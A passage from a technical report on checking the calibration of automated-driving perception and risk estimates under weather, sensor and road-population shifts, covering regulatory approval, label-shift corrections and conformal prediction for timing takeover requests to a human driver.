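Recent work gives more reason to measure each model's calibration separately. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports consistently low calibration error for the YOLO family of fast, lightweight detectors, in both clear and bad weather. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 20.2% in clear weather to 28.4% in rain, and was also higher in fog, snow and darkness. The error of a third detector, apparently transformer-based, rose from 43.8% in clear weather to 57.9% at night. Munir and colleagues, by contrast, found that Faster R-CNN's calibration improved in fog, so a detector's name is a poor guide to its calibration after different training and on different images.

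*Generalization Under Scrutiny* adds that a shift can make a detector either overconfident or underconfident, and that this error can vary with an object's type, size and position in the image.

Better accuracy under a shift doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024), training on more varied images made a detector more accurate in new conditions but worsened its calibration in both new and familiar ones. Adding an alignment step to the training improved accuracy and calibration in the new conditions.

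*Query2Uncertainty* tested calibration methods for camera and lidar 3D detectors on nuScenes, using ten artificial corruptions at three severities. It fitted every method on 40% of the uncorrupted validation data and reports that its own method, which considers how unusual the detector's internal data are, beat standard ones with and without corruption. The comparison ranks the methods but doesn't establish that any of them is good enough to time a takeover request.

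There is less evidence for bird's-eye-view models, which combine several sensors into a map of the surroundings seen from above. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) placed dirt patterns over nuScenes camera images and found that adding radar and lidar improved the model's accuracy in marking out vehicles, but this result doesn't measure calibration. For end-to-end driving, *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) addresses sensors that degrade unequally. Both kinds of model come closer than a single detector to the whole-task estimate that a takeover request needs, but public measurements of their calibration before and after a sensor shift seem to be missing.

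### Missing objects leave no score

The studies above mostly measure calibration on the objects a detector reports. The detector in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated but missed 280 of 1,000 pedestrians. In fog, it might report only 400 boxes at 90% confidence, with 360 correct. It would still be perfectly calibrated, but it would miss 640 pedestrians.

After a shift, detectors commonly seem to fail by missing objects at the score threshold chosen for use. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that most errors by the Faster R-CNN version Oksuz and colleagues tested were of this kind, and that thresholds tuned once on familiar data don't guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

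A car needs different evidence to identify false detections than to identify missed objects. If a detector reports a bridge shadow as a lorry with 95% confidence, the car can compare that detection with the radar data. If the detector misses a real lorry, the car needs other clues, such as a vehicle that vanishes after being visible for several seconds or a sudden drop in the number of lidar returns from the road surface. A lorry that no sensor ever detected provides no such clue, and the car may record the lane as empty.

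The remaining scores can still indicate that a whole image is poor. Oksuz and colleagues averaged the uncertainty of the three most confident detections in each image. In a test on everyday photographs, this average rose with the severity of the corruption, and detection accuracy fell as the average rose. A failure estimate could use this average as an input. But an image of an empty motorway at night would also contain few confident detections, so a system that relied on the average alone might request a takeover because there was no traffic.

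### Artificial corruption and real bad weather

Most of the detector tests above used computer-generated fog, blur or noise. Researchers can then test the same street with and without fog, so any change in the result comes from the fog. However, the generated fog may not resemble real fog.

*S2R-Bench* compares real bad weather with simulated bad weather. It contains 10,117 labelled images, with matching lidar and radar data, from 151 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on clear-weather data, then tested them on recordings made in real bad weather and on clear recordings that they had altered with published simulation methods. The table gives the detectors' average precision for cars.

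| Sensor and condition | Real recordings | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, light snow | 54.1% | 15.1% to 33.2% |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2% | 18.6% to 33.2% |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6% | 24.4% |
| Lidar, misalignment | 40.2% | 3.7% to 6.8% |
| Camera, light snow | 25.2% | 21.8% to 31.4% |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1% | 15.4% to 22.4% |
| Camera, fog | 7.9% | 22.7% to 30.6% |

The camera ranges leave out a fourth simulation method, which scored 38.8% in every condition and so probably left the images unchanged.

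For lidar, simulated snow and fog were harsher than the real recordings. For the camera, simulated fog and moderate snow were milder than the real recordings, and only simulated light snow came close. One likely reason is that the simulations alter a clean image, whereas real snow also freezes onto the lens and covers the cars to be detected.

But the real and simulated data came from different drives, so the comparison is less certain. Fog should hardly affect radar, yet a detector using one of the two radars scored 9.0% in real fog and 44.1% in moderate snow. The lidar detector also did better in moderate snow than in light snow. Differences in roads, traffic or distance to the other cars probably explain part of these results.

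*S2R-Bench* measures accuracy, not calibration, so it doesn't show whether real fog also harms calibration more than artificial fog does. If it does, the camera results in artificial fog are too optimistic. A manufacturer can use artificial corruption to test many levels of severity on the same scenes, but should then check some of those levels against real recordings. The closest comparison would come from repeated drives on one route in similar traffic, with a reference instrument measuring visibility.

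### A test of increasing severity

The following procedure is meant to find the point at which a fixed threshold stops giving adequate warning. It uses the 20-second windows and 0.11% threshold from the earlier examples, and all figures are illustrative.

#### Choosing the conditions

Engineers test each condition at levels well inside the limit set by the operational design domain (ODD), at the limit and just outside it. If the ODD requires 150 metres of visibility at 130 km/h, they might test 1,000, 300, 150 and 100 metres. They need the 100-metre test because the car keeps driving while it confirms the reading and waits for the fallback user to take over.

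Sensor faults need their own series of test levels, since an ODD description may not mention them. A manufacturer could cover 5%, 10% and 20% of a lens with dirt, or turn a camera by 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 degrees. To test the effects of ageing and part replacement, it could fit worn sensors from older test cars and approved spare parts from different production batches.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical, since ten conditions at four levels each already give 720 pairs. It makes sense to start with pairs that share a cause or often occur together, such as low sun and wet roads, or road salt and darkness in winter.

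#### Holding the threshold fixed

The test must use the same software, threshold and any score correction that the car will use. If an engineer chose a new threshold for each level of fog, the test would measure how well the system could perform with information it won't have on the road.

The fixed rules should be off during the first run. Otherwise the visibility rule would trigger a takeover request before the fog got thick enough to test the estimate. A second run with the rules on shows how well the complete system performs.

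Some variation in calibration is normal even when the sensors stay the same. For example, the SRP monitor's false alarm rate drifted from its 5% target on new simulated routes. A second clear-weather test on different routes would therefore help engineers distinguish the effect of fog from ordinary variation.

#### Counting missed and unneeded requests

For each window, engineers record whether the score crossed the threshold and whether the car would have failed without a request. A request counts as missed if the car would have failed but the score did not cross the threshold, and as unneeded if the score crossed the threshold but the car would not have failed. The table gives possible results for 100,000 windows at each level.

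| Visibility | Failures predicted | Failures observed | Windows with a request | Missed requests | Unneeded requests | Failure rate without a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 100 | 100 | 5,000 | 20 | 4,920 | 0.02% |
| 300 m | 140 | 150 | 7,000 | 35 | 6,885 | 0.04% |
| 150 m (ODD limit) | 180 | 300 | 8,000 | 130 | 7,830 | 0.14% |
| 100 m (outside) | 200 | 900 | 7,500 | 650 | 7,250 | 0.70% |

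The last column is the share of windows below the threshold that end in failure. At 150 metres this share exceeds 0.11%, so on average a request would have been worthwhile even in the windows the system treated as safe. The manufacturer could improve the estimate, or it could require better visibility and test more levels between 150 and 300 metres to find a suitable limit.

The system makes fewer requests at 100 metres than at 150, although three times as many windows end in failure. This can happen if the detector loses so many vehicles that the road looks empty. An engineer who looked only at unneeded requests would think the system had improved.

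On the road, neighbouring windows above the threshold would form a single request, so drivers would be interrupted less often than the table suggests. The manufacturer should therefore also report requests per hour to help assess comfort.

#### The amount of driving

Collecting 100,000 windows of 20 seconds each takes about 556 hours of driving, and the four levels in the table take over 2,200 hours. Fog of exactly the right density is also rare. Even with this much data, a count of 20 missed requests gives a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 31 for the true average.

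Simulation can supply most of the windows, and replaying the same scenes at every visibility level makes the levels easier to compare. Most of the real recordings can then come from levels near the limit, where an error would most affect the decision. If they contain many more failures than the simulation at the same visibility, the simulated results shouldn't be used to set the limit.

### Failures the test would not reveal

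The procedure covers only conditions that somebody thought to include. Wildfire smoke, a film of insects or a new type of headlamp could affect the sensors in ways unlike any of the tested levels. Most combinations of conditions, such as a slightly dirty lens in thin fog, also remain untested.

Tests under steady conditions reveal little about sudden changes. When a car leaves a dark tunnel into low sun, or drives into heavy spray, its estimate may go from accurate to inaccurate within a second. The manufacturer would have to test such transitions separately and measure how long the estimate takes to respond.

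The labels that engineers use as the record of what was on the road can also contain errors. Wang and colleagues, for example, based their labels on lidar data. If snow hides a vehicle from the lidar, labels made from the same data may omit it too, so the miss isn't counted. An independent record, such as a known test vehicle's position measured by satellite, avoids this problem on a track but isn't available for ordinary traffic.

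Worn sensors from test cars may be poor substitutes for the sensors in ten-year-old customer cars, which have been driven on salted winter roads and repaired in different workshops. The oldest cars in a new model's test fleet will usually be only a few years old when the manufacturer has to choose the threshold.

Replaying the same scenes also keeps everyone's behaviour the same. In real fog, some drivers slow down, others follow the tail lights ahead too closely, and a few forget to switch on their lights. A failure rate measured by adding artificial fog to ordinary traffic does not account for those changes, even if the simulated sensor data are perfect.

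## Testing calibration when the road population changes

The road population is the mix of vehicles, people and animals that a car encounters, together with their habits. If this population differs from the one in the validation data, the car's risk estimate can be wrong even with clean sensors and perfect weather. Engineers can thicken artificial fog in steps, but they can't vary a population that way, so they have to compare one place, season or year with another.

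### What changes between places, seasons and years

The road population can change within a few metres at a border. Pickup trucks are common in the United States and rare in Germany, and British and Japanese drivers keep left. Drivers may be more willing to make room for a merging car in one country than in another. German road crews mark temporary lanes in yellow, the colour of the permanent lines that separate opposing traffic in the United States.

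Some changes in the road population recur every year, with more caravans in summer, more deer at dusk in autumn, and more children on the streets at midday during school holidays. Other changes are lasting. A dataset recorded before rental e-scooters became common contains few of them, and a new car may have a shape that appears nowhere in the training data.

Software may detect a new kind of road user and still misjudge how they will move. An e-scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but may travel at 20 km/h, covering 11 metres in two seconds when a pedestrian would cover about 3. Software that mistakes the rider for a pedestrian would badly mispredict the rider's path.

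UN Regulation 157 limits lane keeping systems to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists, so vehicle types and merging habits matter most for these systems. But road workers, police officers and families from broken-down cars are sometimes on motorways too, and some of them may be children or wheelchair users. A feature approved for ordinary streets under Regulation 185 would encounter such people every day.

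### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

An early test showed that a difference in vehicles can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar detectors on five collections of driving data and tested each detector on all five. A PointRCNN detector trained on Waymo's American data reached an average precision of 85.3% on nearby, unobstructed cars in that data. A PointRCNN detector trained on KITTI, a collection from around Karlsruhe in Germany, reached 11.9% on the same cars.

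The main cause was the difference in car size. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 metres long, while in Germany it was a hatchback of about 4 metres. Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so a detector has to infer the rest from the cars in its training data. The German-trained detector found most of the American cars but got their dimensions wrong, and a box counted as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was above 0.7. When the researchers gave each detected car its true dimensions, average precision rose from 11.9% to 77.1%.

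They also tried corrections that don't require the true size of every car. The table gives the results on the American data.

| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Trained in Germany, no correction | 11.9% |
| Average size difference added to each finished box | 16.2% |
| Retrained on German scenes with the cars resized to American averages | 53.3% |
| Retrained on ten labelled American scenes | 70.9% |
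| Trained on American data | 85.3% |

Adding the average size difference to the detector's boxes helped little because the boxes had already grown somewhat for the larger cars, so adding more could make them too large. Resizing the cars in the training scenes worked much better, and it needs only average dimensions, which a manufacturer can get from sales or registration data.

These detectors are now old, and the datasets also used different lidars, so car size may explain less of the gap for current models. The study measured accuracy, not calibration. Calibration would also have depended on how closely a predicted box had to match the labeled one to count as correct.

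### Children, skin tone and posture

Detectors miss some groups of people more often than others, so their overall miss rate depends on who is on the road. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and at night these rates rose to 63.2% and 37.7%. The researchers suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image.

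Cascade R-CNN, one of the most accurate of the eight detectors, missed 26.6% of children and 5.1% of adults. Children made up only 3% of the people whose age the researchers labelled, and at that share the detector would miss 5.8% of all pedestrians. Outside a school where 20% of pedestrians are children, it would miss 9.4%, although it would be no worse at detecting either group. This change in the share of children is covariate shift, and a failure estimate could allow for it only if the estimate rose when children were likely to be present.

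Studies disagree on whether pedestrian detectors perform worse for people with darker skin. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, reported that average precision was consistently lower for darker-skinned pedestrians, by 4 to 10 points. Li and colleagues found almost no average difference, with miss rates of 29.7% for darker-skinned people and 30.2% for lighter-skinned people. Three of their detectors missed significantly more of the lighter-skinned group.

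Both studies used the American dataset BDD100K, and the numbers of labelled people in Li and colleagues' test match those in Wilson and colleagues' training images. The disagreement may come from the detectors or the measures. A miss rate measures only the share of people a detector fails to find, whereas average precision also depends on false detections and on how the detector's scores rank its detections.

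Small samples are another possible reason. Wilson and colleagues took their main results from validation images with only 100 darker-skinned people, and calculated that their precision figure for that group could be off by 17 points. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They argue that the gap is unlikely to be pure chance because it also appeared in the larger training set and with several models. A manufacturer can't assume that either result applies to its own detector.

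Detection also varies with posture. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people who had their legs together, held their arms straight, or were side-on to the car, as people crossing the road usually are. An obstacle in front of the legs reduced detection more than one in front of the head. A wheelchair changes the outline of the lower body, so testing wheelchair users as a separate group would be sensible.

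A detector also misses more people when the car requires a higher score to accept a detection. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the minimum score from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate rose from 1.2% to 10.8% for the detector Cascade R-CNN and from 7.2% to 60.6% for another detector, ALFNet. If a detector gives one group lower scores, a single threshold will therefore discard more detections of people in that group before they reach the rest of the software.

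These three studies measured detection performance. To check calibration, a manufacturer would have to compare estimated failure rates with actual ones, separately for scenes with children, wheelchair users and other groups.

### Moving to another city or country

Many ordinary test sets are a poor guide to performance in new places. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) report that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for end-to-end driving models, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They re-split the data so that the training and test places did not overlap, then compared models trained on each split using the same scenes.

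Three models that use cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had not trained at the test locations, while a model without sensors lost only 1.5 points. The share of scenes on which the DiffusionDrive model scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Nearly all of its drop in score came from places that the original training drives had passed, so its earlier score partly reflected memorization of those places.

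Löwens and colleagues had earlier removed Pittsburgh from one model's training data and found no drop, which suggested that memory was not important. Their test used partly computer-generated scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated it with two other models and real recordings, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than 1 point in the other cities.

This finding also means that engineers should test calibration on whole areas held back from training, and preferably on a whole country. Keeping whole drives together, as recommended earlier, is not enough if a drive in the training data passed the same junction as one in the validation data. Failures would then look rarer in validation than they are on unfamiliar roads, and a correction fitted to the validation data would carry that error into use.

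#### From Boston to Singapore

Several recent studies have tested driving models trained in Boston on roads in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, a model trained only on Boston data. Its average path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Letting the model adapt during the test reversed 10% to 36% of the increase in path error and 8% to 46% of the increase in collisions.

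*RoCA* (2025) reports a smaller error of 0.544 metres for the same model and the same change of country, and its own method reduced this to 0.492 metres. The two studies probably trained or scored the model differently, so neither figure is a general measure of how much a change of country worsens performance.

The drop may also depend on how a model learned to drive. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy to imitate Boston drivers. In simulated Singapore traffic, it reached its goal 42% of the time, which rose to over 90% after it practised on Singapore's map with copies of itself as the other traffic. *TerraZero* (2026) used simulated practice from the start. A policy trained only on right-hand traffic scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for one whose training included Singapore.

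Recognising a scene seems to transfer better than choosing what to do in it. In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on driving videos from China and tested it on videos from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States, and other countries. In every region, it scored at least about 92 out of 100 for describing scenes but chose the right driving action only 12% to 13% of the time. The change of country does not fully explain the low figure, since GPT-5 managed only 22% on the benchmark's main test without any special training.

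#### Accuracy and calibration after a move

The transfer results above measure path errors, collisions, success, realism and correct answers. They don't show whether a model's predicted probabilities still match how often it fails when the road population changes.

Munir and colleagues' detector tests, described earlier, included such a move, from Cityscapes images taken mainly in Germany to BDD100K images taken in the United States. Both detectors were much less accurate on the American images, but only FCOS's calibration error rose noticeably. The cameras also differed, so the change in traffic may not have caused these results.

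*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) measured the calibration of models that predict other drivers' lane changes. The models' average calibration error was below 10% without correction, but one model with an error below 6% had large gaps between predicted and observed frequencies in some ranges of probability. A manufacturer could repeat this test in each country.

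### When failures become more common

Suppose that one 20-second window in 1,000 in the validation data leads to a failure, and that nearly all failures involve debris in the lane (the figures in this example and the next are illustrative). From a distance, debris and patches of tar both look like dark specks. One speck in 2,000 is debris and the rest are tar, so the system correctly gives each a failure probability of 0.05%.

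The manufacturer then sells the car in a country where lorries shed ten times as much debris but tar patches are no more common. There, 10 of every 2,009 specks are debris, so the real risk is about 0.5%. The images look the same, so the score is still 0.05%. This is below the threshold of 0.11%, so the car does not ask the driver to take over, even though the real risk is more than four times the threshold.

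This is label shift, and Bayes' rule gives the correction. If π is the share of all windows that lead to a failure, the odds of failure for an input x are

P(failure | x) / P(no failure | x) = [P(x | failure) / P(x | no failure)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The formula assumes that failures look the same as before and so do uneventful windows, which leaves the first bracket unchanged. Only the overall odds change, by a factor of

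r = [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

and a score s becomes

s_new = rs / (1 − s + rs)

If failures rise from 1 in 1,000 windows to 1 in 100, r is 999/99, or about 10.1, and a score of 0.05% becomes 0.50%. Engineers could instead keep the original scores and lower the threshold from 0.11% to about 0.011%, which would trigger the same requests.

Without the correction, the system would miss the same share of failures as before, but there would be many more failures to miss. In the earlier reliability diagram, 108 of 304 failures, or 36%, came from windows below the threshold. With 3,000 failures in the same 300,000 windows, about 1,070 would occur without a takeover request. The share of windows above the threshold that lead to a failure would also rise from 0.5% to 4.7%, so the requests the car did make would look better justified.

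The correction requires scores that were calibrated before the move and a reliable estimate of the new failure rate. Ten failures in the first 1,000 windows would give an estimated rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so r could be from 5 to 19.

Applying the correction to the wrong kind of shift can also do harm. Suppose failures become more common only because there are more roadworks, which the system already scores correctly. The average score then rises without any correction, and multiplying the odds by ten would count the same increase twice. Engineers can check for this by comparing the number of failures the scores predict in the new country with the number they observe.

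They also need to check how a published method defines label shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a calibration method for covariate shift and excludes label shift. However, it uses "label shift" to mean a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs, which is closer to what this report calls concept shift.

### When the same signal means something else

Suppose a car is about to merge in front of a lorry, and the lorry driver flashes the headlights. This means "go ahead" in country A and "stay where you are" in country B. In both countries, lorry drivers flash in half of all merges in front of them. The system learned its scores in country A.

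| Lorry driver's behaviour | System's score | Real risk in country A | Real risk in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashes the headlights | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Doesn't flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

The overall failure rate is 1% in both countries, so r is 1 and the label shift formula leaves the scores unchanged. With a threshold of 0.11%, the car in country B issues a takeover request when the merge is fairly safe and does not issue one when the risk is 1.9%. If failures were more common in country B, the formula would raise both scores, but the flash would still get the lower score.

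Isotonic regression fitted to data from country B would not solve the problem either, because it can't reverse the order of the scores. The best it could do is give every merge a score of 1%, which would be perfectly calibrated but would no longer distinguish a safe merge from a dangerous one. The system needs training data from country B and some way to tell the countries apart, such as the vehicle's position on a map.

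Real differences in habits may be less extreme. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) reports virtual reality experiments in which 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo crossed a two-lane street with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between cars. The participants in Japan chose larger gaps. A pedestrian facing a short gap may therefore be more likely to step out in Germany, even if the scene looks the same to the car. The study compared behaviour and the performance of prediction models, and people may behave differently in front of real cars.

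### Approval across borders

A car can reach a new road population without a new approval. Under the UN's 1958 agreement, member countries recognize each other's approvals, so a German approval of a lane keeping system also counts in Japan. The same will apply to Regulation 185 once it is in force. Automated vehicles from one member country can then go on sale in the others without further checks, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The 1998 agreement, which covers the United States, Canada and China, does not include mutual recognition.

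Recognition spares manufacturers from repeating the same tests in every country, but an authority may have to accept a system whose failure estimate nobody has checked against local traffic.

Britain separately reviews a car before listing it as self-driving, which brings it under a special insurance law. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, last updated in May 2026, sets out what the agency looks for in cars already approved under Regulation 157. The approval must include the United Kingdom in the car's operational design domain (ODD). The documents must also contain adequate evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has sufficiently validated the system in Great Britain.

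The agency states that this review does not affect Britain's duty to recognise foreign approvals. It decides case by case and specifies neither a minimum amount of British driving nor a calibration test. A manufacturer could offer its own evidence, for example by repeating the earlier test on British roads, again with 3,000 independent situations, using windows with scores just below the threshold.

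#### Animals as road users

Regulators also have to decide who belongs to the road population. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user" in the new UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts objected that the definition was critical and asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The working party postponed the question to a July meeting in Brussels and sent the rules forward for the June vote.

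The definition could affect calibration by changing which events engineers label as failures. If one manufacturer counts a collision with a deer as a failure and another doesn't, their systems could both report a 0.1% risk on the same forest road, even though only the first figure includes deer collisions.

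## Responding to a shift and monitoring cars in service

Some distribution shift is inevitable after a car goes on sale, so a manufacturer needs ways to notice it and respond. Its options depend on whether it has new labels, which record whether the system would have failed in recent driving. Labels can take months to collect, so the quickest responses have to work without them. The figures in this section's worked examples are illustrative.

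### Responses that need no new labels

A car can check how unusual the current scene is compared with its validation data. Software describes each scene with a list of measurements, often taken from inside the driving network, and calculates how far the list is from the average. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the current list, μ is the average list, and Σ records how much the measurements vary and which ones vary together. Suppose that image brightness and contrast usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A scene two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2, which is ordinary. A scene that is equally bright but two standard deviations below average in contrast, such as sunlit fog, has a distance of about 9, although neither value is unusual by itself. The method can therefore pick out combinations for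 which nobody wrote a rule. The correction for 3D detectors in *Query2Uncertainty* uses a related idea.

But many unfamiliar scenes are harmless, such as a carnival float on a trailer. An alarm set to flag 1% of ordinary 20-second windows would go off almost twice an hour, so it is better used to make the car more cautious, or to choose recordings for engineers to study, than to trigger takeover requests. It also can't detect concept shift, such as the earlier example of the lorry driver's headlight flash, which looks the same in both countries.

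Engineers can detect other shifts only by comparing many recent windows with the validation data. In the earlier reliability diagram, 13.3% of windows scored above the threshold. If 15% of 10,000 independent recent windows score above it, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error is only about 0.3 percentage points.

Under label shift, the alarm rate can even reveal the new failure rate. If a system raises an alarm before a share t of failures and in a share f of other windows, and alarms now occur in a share a of all windows, then

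π_new = (a − f) / (t − f)

For the earlier predictor, t was 95% and f was 1%. If its alarms rise from 1.09% to 1.94% of windows, failures may have risen from 0.1% to 1%, or they may have stayed at 0.1% while dirty lenses pushed the false alarm rate to 1.85%. The alarm rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Engineers should put the 1% failure rate into the label shift formula and raise the scores only if the first is correct.

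Lowering the threshold makes the car issue requests sooner, even if nobody knows what caused the shift. In the reliability diagram, lowering it from 0.11% to 0.03% would cover another 80,000 windows, which contain 88 failures. With the harm values used earlier, the extra requests would add 80,000 units of harm and prevent 79,200, so the change would bring no net benefit. If a shift had raised the number of failures in those windows to 160, the same change would prevent 144,000 units and be well worth making. A lower threshold helps little when scores fall as the risk rises, as in the earlier fog test at 100 metres' visibility.

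Slowing down helps even if the estimate is wrong. Under the assumptions used for the visibility limit, slowing from 130 to 100 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 148 to 91 metres. With a detection range of 150 metres, it also increases the warning time from 4.2 to 5.4 seconds. The car can slow down without the fallback user and speed up again later, but a slow car can obstruct traffic. Automatic braking also prevented many collisions in RiskMonitor's simulated tests, but in those tests the car braked only when the monitor recognised the danger.

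For a lasting problem, the manufacturer can narrow the operational design domain (ODD), for instance by excluding wet roads at night for cars with one type of camera. This works only if the car can measure whatever accompanies the shift, so rain is much easier to exclude than impatient drivers.

A driving model can also adapt itself to unlabelled data as it drives. SparseDrive recovered some of its lost accuracy in Singapore this way. But the adapted model is no longer the one the manufacturer validated.

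### Recalibrating and retraining

With labels from the new conditions, engineers can refit the correction that turns scores into probabilities, for example by Platt scaling. If one window in 1,000 leads to a failure, they need about 50,000 windows, or 278 hours of driving, to see 50 failures. If the model predicted only 25, the refit should roughly double the predicted odds of failure, although the 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from about 1.5 to 2.6. Refitting can't change which windows rank as riskiest. A correction fitted to winter driving may also be wrong by summer.

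Retraining can change both the ranking and the driving. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, for example, first trained a driving policy in Boston, then greatly improved it with simulated practice on Singapore's map. But a retrained network produces different scores, so earlier evidence about calibration no longer applies. It may also drive worse on roads it used to handle well. Engineers therefore have to repeat the validation under both old and new conditions.

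### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from past errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Suppose a system predicts how many seconds it can keep driving safely, and its engineers want it to overestimate that time in at most 1% of cases.

Engineers take 999 independent cases, none of them used for training, in which the system reached its limit at a known time. For each case, they subtract the actual time to the limit from the predicted time, so a positive error means the system overestimated. They sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. If that error is 3.2 seconds, the system subtracts 3.2 seconds from every new prediction. To give the fallback user 10 seconds, it issues the request when the original prediction falls to 13.2 seconds.

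The reduced prediction is guaranteed to be too long in at most 1% of new cases, provided they are of the same kind as the others. The error in such a case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the limit only if it takes one of the last 10.

The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption because a case from a snowy road is more likely to land near the top of a ranking built from dry-road cases.

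Even without a shift, the 1% error rate is an average over all conditions. If 95% of cases are on dry roads with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% are in spray with an error rate of 10.5%, the overall rate is 1%, so the guarantee holds even though more than one prediction in ten is too optimistic in spray. The 1% is also an average over the sets of calibration cases the engineers might have collected. With a particular set of 999 cases, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

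Engineers could calculate a separate limit for spray, but a 1% target requires at least 99 cases in each group. The example has about 50 spray cases, so the limit would have to be the 51st smallest of 50 errors, which doesn't exist.

The same method can set a threshold on the failure probability. The calibration cases are 999 windows that led to a failure, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among them. If the data remain exchangeable, on average at least 99% of future failures will score at or above the threshold. At one failure per 1,000 windows, collecting the 999 cases would take about 5,550 hours of driving. The guarantee also does not limit unneeded requests. In the reliability diagram, 6.6% of failures scored below 0.03%, so a miss rate of 1% would need a lower threshold, which would trigger a request in more than 40% of all windows.

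#### Weighting cases for new conditions

In 2019, Tibshirani, Foygel Barber, Candès and Ramdas extended the method to covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Each calibration case gets a weight w equal to how common its kind of input is in the new conditions, divided by how common it was in the old ones. The limit L is the smallest value for which

Σ wᵢ [eᵢ ≤ L] / (Σ wᵢ + w_new) ≥ 0.99

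where eᵢ is the error in case i, the square bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, and w_new is the weight of the new case.

Suppose the car moves to a region where 30% of cases involve spray instead of 5%. With the old limit, the overall error rate would rise from 1% to 3.5%. Under the weighted method, each case in spray counts 6 times and each dry case about 0.74 times. For a new case in spray, the limit can't be lower than the largest error among the 50 spray cases, because leaving out even one would exceed the 1% allowance. The unequal weights make the 999 cases only about as informative as 430 equally weighted ones.

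The method needs no labels from the new region, but it needs the right weights. Engineers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, but errors in that classifier weaken the guarantee. If the validation data contain no snow, reweighting them cannot account for snow in the new region. The method also assumes that the distribution of errors for a given input stays the same, so it does not protect against concept shift.

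#### Adjusting the limit after each outcome

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the limit as results arrive. After case t, the error rate used to choose the next limit becomes

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target, errₜ is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the method reacts. With a target of 1% and γ at 0.005, one overly optimistic prediction lowers the working rate from 1% to about 0.5%, so the limit moves from the 990th smallest error to about the 995th. Undoing that step takes 99 correct predictions.

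Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate approaches the target in the long run, whatever kind of shift occurs. With a 1% target and these settings, however, their bound guarantees only that the average after 10,000 outcomes is within about 2 percentage points of the target. All the errors could also fall in one foggy week, as long as the average over the year stayed near the target.

The method also requires feedback after every case on whether the prediction was right. In weather forecasting this feedback arrives the next day, but it is usually unavailable after a car has handed over control.

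### The missing outcome

When the fallback user takes over, nobody can see what would have happened if the system had kept driving. The request may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary, and the recording of the human's uneventful driving could look the same in both cases. In the earlier reliability diagram, the windows above the threshold contained 196 of the 304 failures. On the road, the car would request a takeover in those windows, so most of their outcomes would be missing.

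Outcomes below the threshold are easier to observe, but they can also mislead. In the band just below it, the scores predicted 48 failures and 88 occurred. If alert users noticed half of the 88 problems and took over without a request, the manufacturer would count only 44 failures, close to the 48 predicted, and conclude that the scores were accurate.

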